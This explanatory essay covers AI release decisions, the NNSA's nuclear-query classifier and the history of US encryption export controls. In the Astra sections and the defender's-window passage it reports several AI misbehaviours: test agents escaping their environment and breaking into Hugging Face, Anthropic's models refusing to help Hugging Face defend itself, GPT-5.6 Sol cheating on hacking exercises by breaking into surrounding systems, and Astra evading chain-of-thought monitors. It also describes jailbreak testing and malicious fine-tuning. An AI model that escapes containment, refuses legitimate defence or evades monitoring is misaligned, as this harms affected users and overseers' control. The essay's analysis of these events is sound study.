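Private companies struggle to write or grade test questions about nuclear weapons because much of the relevant knowledge is Restricted Data. They may not know which answers are dangerous, and the people who do know can't freely tell them. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons.

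In April 2024, NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of tests, the NNSA gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency had prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it.

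Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. To test it, the company wrote artificial conversations based on examples from the NNSA, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked the labels, then Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. This let them test the classifier without the agency revealing the secrets behind its judgments or Anthropic handing over its users' conversations.

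In the preliminary test, which Anthropic reported in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Since 96.2% of its labels were correct overall, about 73% of the test prompts were weapons queries, if missing such queries was its only kind of error. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 or 90 were harmless. That is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none in a sample of 80.

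The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of its real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

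Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. Its public announcement described the method but left out the list of warning signs and the test prompts. The NNSA kept the classified knowledge on which the list was based. Other companies can therefore copy the procedure but need the agency's help to supply the dangerous details.

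### Which parts of a test to publish

People who build safety tests disagree about how much of them to make public. The AI Cyber Challenge shows what outsiders can learn from a full set of test materials. Zhang and colleagues tried to find the planted flaws with fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws without any language model. Someone who saw only the 86% success rate might have credited AI with much more of the result.

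Publication also risks data contamination, because later models may be trained on the published tasks. For their own comparison of repair agents, Zhang and colleagues chose a model whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final's tasks existed. The ready-made public tests for Inspect carry the same risk of contamination.

Test builders differ in what they publish and what they keep private. DARPA's organisers kept the scored tasks secret until the competition, but gave teams three practice rounds with a separate set. Inspect's software is public, and each tester can decide whether to publish its questions. The NNSA shared warning signs with one company, Anthropic, but kept the underlying knowledge secret. The NSA's benchmark for the cyber skills of frontier models is classified. The more a tester withholds, the more everyone else has to trust its results. Outsiders can't repeat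 the nuclear classifier's test, for example, so they have to rely on what Anthropic and the NNSA report about its accuracy.

How long a test should stay private depends on why it is private. If the only worry is that models will learn the answers, secrecy loses most of its value once models can solve the test anyway, which can happen quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built to test hacking skills. Secrecy still matters for tests that contain instructions for a weapon, because the instructions stay dangerous even after every new model can pass.

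## How export limits on encryption were lifted

The CORONA photographs and Ghidra belonged to the US government, so it could choose when to release them. Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, was harder to control because private researchers and companies developed strong versions of their own. The government limited its spread mainly through export controls and lifted most of them in January 2000. Strong encryption is now standard in browsers, phones and messaging apps.

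### Two discoveries of public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that managing all those keys was difficult for the armed forces. Like everyone else, he assumed shared keys were unavoidable until he came across a wartime report from the Bell telephone company, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver knew what the noise was and could subtract it. The caller needed no secret because the receiver did part of the encryption.

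In 1970 Ellis proved in a classified paper that coded messages could work in the same way, but he had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one and described it in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The receiver chooses two prime numbers, P and Q, and keeps them secret. The receiver sends only their product, N, which anyone may see. The sender raises the message, written as a number, to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder.

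For example, if P is 5 and Q is 7, then N is 35. To send the message 3, the sender divides 3^35 by 35 and gets a remainder of 12. The receiver then needs two helper numbers. One is 5, because 5 × P leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1. The other is 3, because 3 × Q leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by P − 1. The receiver finds that 12^5 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and that 12^3 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both results is 3, the original message. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and 12 can't follow these steps without splitting 35 into its primes, which is easy for 35 but extremely hard when the primes are very long.

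Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon worked out how two people could agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997. Ellis explained that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it, so agencies usually reveal such work only once secrecy no longer has any benefit.

By then the methods had been public for two decades. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, along with the method that Williamson had found. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT developed RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. They offered a copy of their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one.

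Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its significance. Soldiers rarely need to communicate securely with strangers, as businesses routinely do. He probably went too far in suggesting that GCHQ didn't connect the idea with the problem of distributing keys, since Ellis started from that problem. But Ellis described no secret work on digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The public researchers saw them as a main use of the technique.

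### The NSA's attempts to slow publication

The NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although it accepted that they had used no secret material. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) recounts what followed. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers, to warn that publishing such work could break the law on arms exports. Stanford's lawyer thought that publication was legal, but told Hellman that if he lost in court, the university couldn't go to jail for him. That October, Hellman presented two students' research for them at an IEEE conference, because a professor would be easier to defend. The students stood beside him on the stage, and nobody prosecuted him.

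*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Meyer had given only his home address and that a Senate committee found he had acted on his own initiative. Official pressure came in 1978, when the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle got a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The office withdrew both orders within the year, after protests.

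The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, also wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography. An internal NSA history described his bill as "dead on arrival". He settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent their papers to the agency and to journals at the same time. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The system lasted about ten years, until cryptography had too many uses for the system to keep up.

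The NSA had more influence over standards. It pressed IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the government adopted in 1977 for its sensitive but unclassified data. The agency wanted 48 bits, and the two settled on 56. Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the NSA had tried to weaken the standard.

### The 40-bit limit

After the Second World War, armies and governments bought nearly all encryption equipment, so the US put it on the list of munitions. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains why this became a serious obstacle to business. Exporters needed a separate State Department licence for each sale, naming the customer, and approval could take weeks or months. A software company that sold through shops and dealers often didn't know who its customers were. The rules also took no account of whether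 customers could buy similar products from foreign suppliers.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster export approval for products that used one of two approved ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many as a 40-bit key. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys one by one and will on average need to try half of them.

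In January 1997 RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths. Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, won the 40-bit prize in three and a half hours. He used about 250 idle university computers, which together tried 100 billion keys an hour (Goldberg, 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*). The decoded message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." The table shows how long his machines would have needed to try every key of a given length. It also lists public searches, some using thousands of computers, that Clayton recorded in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*.

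| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all at 100 billion an hour | Public search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours | 3.5 hours (1997) |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 117 days | 13 days (1997) |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 82 years | About 90 days for a DES key (1997) |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 21,000 years | 60% of keys tried after four years (2001) |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 4 × 10^23 years | None |

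In July 1998 a machine built to crack DES found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, and the government later replaced the standard. Faster computers make no practical difference to a search for a 128-bit key.

Even 40-bit encryption was inconvenient for the NSA. Diffie and Landau point out that an interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. It can record every encrypted message if there are only a few, but if a large share of messages are encrypted, even weakly, it runs out of storage before any decryption begins.

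### The cost to lawful users

American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how Apple, Microsoft and Lotus therefore produced foreign versions of their software with weak encryption or none. Many smaller companies couldn't afford to make two versions, so their American customers got the weak one too. No law limited the encryption Americans could use at home, but the export rules had much the same effect. Diffie and Landau believe that by the 1990s the government valued the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for their effect abroad.

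Ordinary customers usually relied on whatever encryption came with their computers, but anyone determined to get strong encryption, including a careful criminal, could order a foreign product. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies, in nearly 70 countries, that made or distributed encryption products. On average, these products were about as good as American ones. Some countries had controls of their own, but the U.S. government had no authority over these companies.

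Protection was weak partly because of the export limit, but also because encryption was expensive to build into a product and few buyers asked for it. Inman later said that foreigners had encrypted much less of their traffic than he had feared, because hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. This low demand makes it hard to tell how much the controls achieved. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, but still judged that the controls had held back the spread of encryption for forty years.

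The export limits continued to weaken security after they were lifted. In 2015 researchers found that many browsers and websites still supported export-grade encryption, and that attackers could trick them into using it. One of these attacks, FREAK, relied on 512-bit RSA keys, which by then could be broken in hours. (RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table, because an attacker can break one by factoring a number instead of trying every key.) Kehl and colleagues blame the decision in the 1990s to make separate domestic and export versions.

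### Why the government gave way

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government maintained that the controls served national security, foreign policy and law enforcement. It first looked for a way to allow strong encryption and still read the messages. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device for telephones with 80-bit encryption. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and combine the halves when investigators had legal authority. Of 320 comments on the plan, two were favourable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Few people bought the chip, but officials kept pursuing government access to keys and began offering looser export limits in exchange.

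In 1996 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, finished an 18-month study that Congress had asked for. It concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and that products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export. Opponents of the controls had expected little from the panel, since many of its sixteen members had worked in government and thirteen had security clearances. The panel also found that people could debate the policy sensibly without classified information, which undercut officials who said that the real reasons for the controls were secret. Kehl and colleagues think the report had a powerful effect on the debate, while Diffie and Landau saw no immediate effect on policy. Both may be right, because the government did free 56-bit products, but only two years later.

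That November, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. This was a smaller concession than it looked. Commerce normally has to consider whether comparable products are available abroad, but the order removed that duty for encryption (White House, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, 1996). Clinton stated that exports could do harm even if such products were available abroad, and that the evidence was too secret for a court to review. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote on licences. Under the new rules, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. The government dropped that condition in September 1998.

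The order also required officials to control encryption software based on what it does, regardless of any information it might contain. This mattered because several people were arguing that code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could export a book on cryptography and a disk containing the source code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but restricted the disk. Philip Zimmermann had released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It reached users abroad although it had been uploaded only to American sites, and the Justice Department investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code in a typeface that computers could scan easily, and the government took no action.

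Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, took the argument furthest by suing for the right to publish his encryption program online without a licence. He won in a district court and, in 1999, before three appeal judges. The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never did because the government changed its rules and persuaded the court that the dispute was moot. Karn had already lost his case in 1996. The litigation therefore left no firm precedent, but it gave the government a good reason to settle the question before it reached the Supreme Court.

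Companies' main argument to Congress was that the controls cost them sales. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The wide range suggests that nobody knew the figure, but it got attention. The SAFE Act, a bill to lift most of the controls, eventually had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a comfortable majority but fewer than the roughly 290 votes needed there to override a veto. In 1999 the bill passed all five committees required to consider it. In September, as the bill headed for a full vote, the White House announced that it would make similar changes itself. Diffie and Landau note that this let the administration keep powers that a new law would have taken away. Vice President Al Gore, who made the announcement, was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

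Commercial demand, expressed through Congress, seems to best explain when the limits were lifted. Online shopping and banking had turned encryption from a specialist product into something millions of people needed, which no court ruling or expert report could have done. PGP mainly showed that officials couldn't stop free software from spreading, but it did not put strong encryption into the products most people used. The Bernstein case probably mattered most for source code, which got its own exemption. The government also wanted to buy cheap commercial software with good security, which companies had little reason to make if they couldn't export it.

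### The rules of January 2000 and the controls that remain

The Commerce Department published the new rules on 14 January 2000, and key length largely stopped mattering. Companies had to submit each "retail" product, meaning one sold widely and not customised for each buyer, for a single review. If they heard nothing within 30 days, they could start exporting it. They could often sell other products to foreign businesses but not to foreign governments. People who published source code freely online only had to notify the department. In July, after the European Union had lifted its own internal controls, the US dropped the licence requirement for exports to EU members and several other countries.

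Diffie and Landau called the rules a clever compromise. Individuals and small companies could get strong encryption, while the products that protect national communication networks, the NSA's main targets, stayed under tighter control. The State Department still licenses encryption designed for military use, and the Commerce Department still restricts exports to embargoed countries and reviews certain products before companies can ship them.

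### How far the comparison with AI holds

The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models reminded several writers of this history. LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) compares it to the years when officials treated encryption software as a weapon and investigated people who shared it. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, also says strong cryptography was once in a similar position.

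The comparison with encryption works best for open-weight models. Like PGP, they spread beyond anyone's control once they are online, and foreign developers offer alternatives. The comparison works much less well for hosted models, because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, while Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP. A capable programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published paper, but building a frontier model takes far more money and computing power. A government can therefore enforce an export ban on a hosted model, at least until someone else builds an equivalent.

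In 1982, Wallerstein thought that voluntary review of papers would be much harder to apply in fields other than cryptography. The NSA understood cryptography well enough to judge its papers, and the field was far smaller than AI research is today, with a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year.

The two technologies also do different kinds of harm. Encryption can hide a criminal's messages, while an AI model with strong cyber skills can help someone break into computers, so the National Research Council's conclusion that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm doesn't automatically apply to AI. Weakening the public version also affects users differently, because 40-bit encryption left them with protection that a student could break, whereas limiting a model's hacking skills gives them less help finding flaws but doesn't create new ones.

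Fixed thresholds cause problems for both encryption and AI as technology improves. The 40-bit limit left users with less protection as computers got faster, and a fixed limit on AI capability would apply to more models over time, including many that are no longer unusual. The rules of 2000 largely avoided this problem because they were based on the type of product and the buyer. Vetted access to AI models also depends on the buyer.

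The strongest parallel between encryption limits and AI restrictions is the harm to defenders. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while doing little to fix the weak systems that attackers exploit. The harm depends on who is excluded. Anthropic's policy let selected defenders use Mythos 5, but the export order excluded foreigners who protect hospitals and banks in allied countries, which made it closer to the old encryption limits than Anthropic's policy was.

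## How AI developers decide whether to release

Government officials decided who could export strong encryption, but an AI developer decides who may use its model unless a government steps in. The developer is also usually the first to learn what the model can do. Five factors bear on the decision to release: how capable the model is, how well its safeguards hold, how much it would add to the tools people already have, how much it would help defenders, and whether the developer could reverse the release.

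To measure capability, a developer has to test the model at its most dangerous, because a model that refuses to hack gets the same score as one that can't if the tester only asks for an attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools and settings. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the model.

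The developer then tests the safeguards separately. It can argue that attackers won't get dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do much damage, or that the people with access can be trusted, and each argument needs its own evidence.

The benefit to defenders depends on timing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. Withholding a model or adding poorly designed safeguards uses up some of that time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but they refused to help, and it had to use an open Chinese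 model instead.

Developers need to be surer of their other judgments about a release when they can't reverse it. A company that hosts a model can correct some mistakes after launch, but it loses that ability if it publishes the weights.

### Marginal risk

A release may do little extra harm if people can already get a similar tool. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it, given the other tools available. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability.

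The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand criminals each attempt one computer attack a year, and each success costs the victim $1 million. If a developer releases its new model, 3% of the attacks will succeed, unless the criminals have a better tool. The developer won't release a model that adds more than $5 million a year in expected harm.

| Best alternative (invented) | Success rate without the release | Harm without the release | Harm with the release | Marginal risk | Decision |
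|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tools | 1% | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million | Withhold |
| A rival's model, nearly as good | 2.8% | $28 million | $30 million | $2 million | Release |
| A rival's model, better | 4% | $40 million | $40 million | $0 | Release |

The same model fails when the only alternatives are older tools and passes once a rival has released something similar. It can also pass by helping defenders. If its release let them repair so many flaws that only 0.8% of attacks succeeded, it would reduce harm by $2 million even where criminals had only older tools.

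A model can pose a low marginal risk even when total harm is high. In the second row of the table, the model passes the test although victims still lose $30 million a year. Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose five companies release models in turn, each raising the success rate by 0.4 percentage points, from 1% to 3% in total. Each release adds $4 million to annual losses and passes the test, but together they add $20 million, which would have stopped a single release.

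Developers can use a fixed baseline so that models already released don't make a new one look harmless. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, for example, compares how much a model helps a novice with what the novice could do using the tools available in 2021. The drawback is that a company may withhold something that anyone can get elsewhere. Governments face the same problem when they restrict technology that is available abroad.

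Real estimates are much rougher than the example, because nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack or how often they would succeed. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds and judgment instead.

### GPT-2

OpenAI had no published threshold for release when it announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the smallest version, with 124 million weights, and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, until November.

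OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model gave outside researchers time to study the smaller versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes this work. In one survey, readers rated the credibility of text from the largest version at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI cited the small gain in credibility as a reason to release the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse.

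That was an argument about marginal risk, measured mainly against OpenAI's previous release. Each stage made the next one look like a smaller step, so although staging worked well for gathering evidence, it did little to restrain further releases. That weakness probably did little harm here, since GPT-2 was not very dangerous.

### The rules of three developers

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The April 2025 version, which it applied to its 2026 models, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so other policies cover most ordinary cybercrime.

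Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit attacks today, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can do either of two things:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
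- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when a person has given it only a general goal

OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

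OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even when these conditions aren't met, rivals can influence a decision, because the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary reviews.

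Anthropic has moved further from fixed commitments. In the first version of its policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It loosened this promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi described the main change as the end of Anthropic's commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else had done so first. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has an appendix of commitments related to competitors and separate recommendations for the whole industry.

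Much of the new policy relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They are supposed to disclose when a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. This disclosure is useful because a marginal figure alone would leave out the $30 million in the invented example. Anthropic's leaders still decide whether to release a model. But according to Anthropic, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has been able to request outside review of these reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

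Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This is close to a marginal-risk test. Before releasing such a model publicly, the company must prepare a safety case, a documented argument that its protections make the risk acceptable, for review by an internal governance body. Under the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind's use of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, which requires the company to keep its protections stronger than those of the rival it is responding to.

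### GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, after several days of testing, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold, and the company released Astra two days later.

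Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. This was weaker evidence of its ability than it looked, because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but got in using a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

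Tests on widely used software were more convincing. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system, along with standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra took less than 12 hours to find a previously unknown flaw in the operating system and use it to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

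Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. That result fits poorly with the Critical threshold, which refers to "many hardened" systems, although Irregular and OpenAI may have defined "hardened" differently or allowed the model different amounts of time. OpenAI had to extrapolate from a small number of successes to apply the Critical label, which was the cautious choice because the label brought stricter duties.

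The company justified the release by its safeguards rather than by what rivals had done. Tested without its external classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests written as jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini pointed out that Astra still complied with the other 8.5%. The comparison also favours Astra, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models.

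The public version has additional safeguards. A fast classifier picks out conversations about dangerous subjects, and a slower model decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI also applies tighter limits to accounts it considers risky. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks in the combined system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help write attacks, and the company added protections against them before launch.

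OpenAI also withheld the strongest cyber functions from the public. With the default safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept attacks, which show that a flaw is real. It completed 92% with the safeguards for approved users of Daybreak, OpenAI's vetted-access programme. OpenAI first limited the most advanced work to a small group of testers that included the US government. It acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

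After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra might attack something without a malicious user. It gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and left a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. But Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. The monitors also run while Astra works, so they may notice a harmful action too late. Astra seems better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to check, which weakens the evidence for its good behaviour.

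It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own procedure. OpenAI had expected to update the 2025 framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework also calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, while smaller-scale work continued. The two-week pause was a response to Hugging Face, not to the finding about Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements. OpenAI arguably kept to the purpose of its rule, but it wrote the standard while preparing to release the model that had to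 meet it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get access within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). At the end of that month, OpenAI pulled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1, over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). Government requests can also delay a release.

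### Worst-case tests for open weights

Nearly all of Astra's safeguards depend on OpenAI hosting the model, since anyone with the weights could remove those safeguards. OpenAI's framework therefore treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a new decision and calls for tests in which the developer retrains the model as an attacker might.

Before OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it tested how dangerous the larger one could become if someone retrained it for misuse. It had postponed the launch in July to allow more safety tests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the model to stop refusing and then tried to make it as dangerous as they could, an approach they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related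 to creating threats and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises by writing and running code.

OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, one of its hosted models, to assess the absolute danger, and with other open-weight models to assess the marginal risk. The retrained model did worse than o3, which had not itself reached the High level in either area. It was slightly better than other open-weight models at some biological tasks but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI used both comparisons in deciding to publish.

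This test is much more demanding than checking whether the published version refuses, and few attackers have OpenAI's training data, specialists or computing power. Still, "worst case" slightly overstates it, because better training methods and tools could make the same weights more capable years later, when OpenAI could do nothing about the copies. The results also applied only to a model well behind the company's best. OpenAI had already placed Astra at the Critical level before any such retraining, so the same test would give OpenAI a strong reason not to publish Astra's weights.

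### Developers as judges of their own products

OpenAI wrote the thresholds for Astra, chose most of the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders could read only a summary of the internal safeguards report, because the company withheld details that might help attackers. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the secrecy makes a poor decision hard to detect.

Developers have financial reasons both to release a model and to restrict it. A public launch brings in subscriptions and keeps customers from moving to a rival. But a company can also sell restricted access to security firms, and describing a model as too dangerous for the public is good advertising. Forlini reported that OpenAI saw sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. A company with these incentives might exaggerate a model's danger while access is restricted, then soon afterwards exaggerate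 the strength of its safeguards when it releases the model.

The timing of a reorganisation at OpenAI added to these doubts. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July to streamline before a stock market listing. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. Neither side disputes that separate senior staff were assigned these subjects (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). That arrangement could work well, but it was new when OpenAI had to make its hardest release decision so far.

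Some evidence suggests that the rules restrain OpenAI. It delayed Astra by several weeks, and it estimated that its new internal monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. It also published unflattering findings, such as a decline in how well people can monitor the model. But commercial interests can explain part of this, because a major attack carried out with Astra would have badly damaged OpenAI's business.

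Outside testing helps most with measuring capability and less with the final decision. Irregular ran its own challenges and reported a result that did not quite match OpenAI's, but it had no say in whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Anthropic's outside reviewers have a broader task, examining the company's account of its overall risk, but the company still selects them, subject to the trust's approval. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on company frameworks. If a law only holds a developer to its own framework, the developer still chooses the threshold and can rewrite a strict one it expects to miss.

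## How access for vetted users widens

A developer that withholds its strongest cyber functions from the public can still offer them to people it has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic began doing this in early 2026, with a pilot scheme and a small group of partners. By December, individual researchers could apply to either company for access, but few organisations could get the least restricted versions.

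### Why defenders get more than the public

"Differential access" means arranging access to a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Attackers can eventually get a similar model by waiting for one with open weights, stealing one or, if they work for a rich government, building their own. If a developer withholds its model from everyone until then, defenders lose time they need.

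How tightly a developer should control access depends on how much risk the capability adds. If the added risk is small, the developer can promote access by publishing the tool and helping defenders adopt it, for instance with free credits. If the risk is larger, it can manage access by checking users and limiting what each may do. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as those only government hackers have had, it can deny access by default and admit a handful of defenders.

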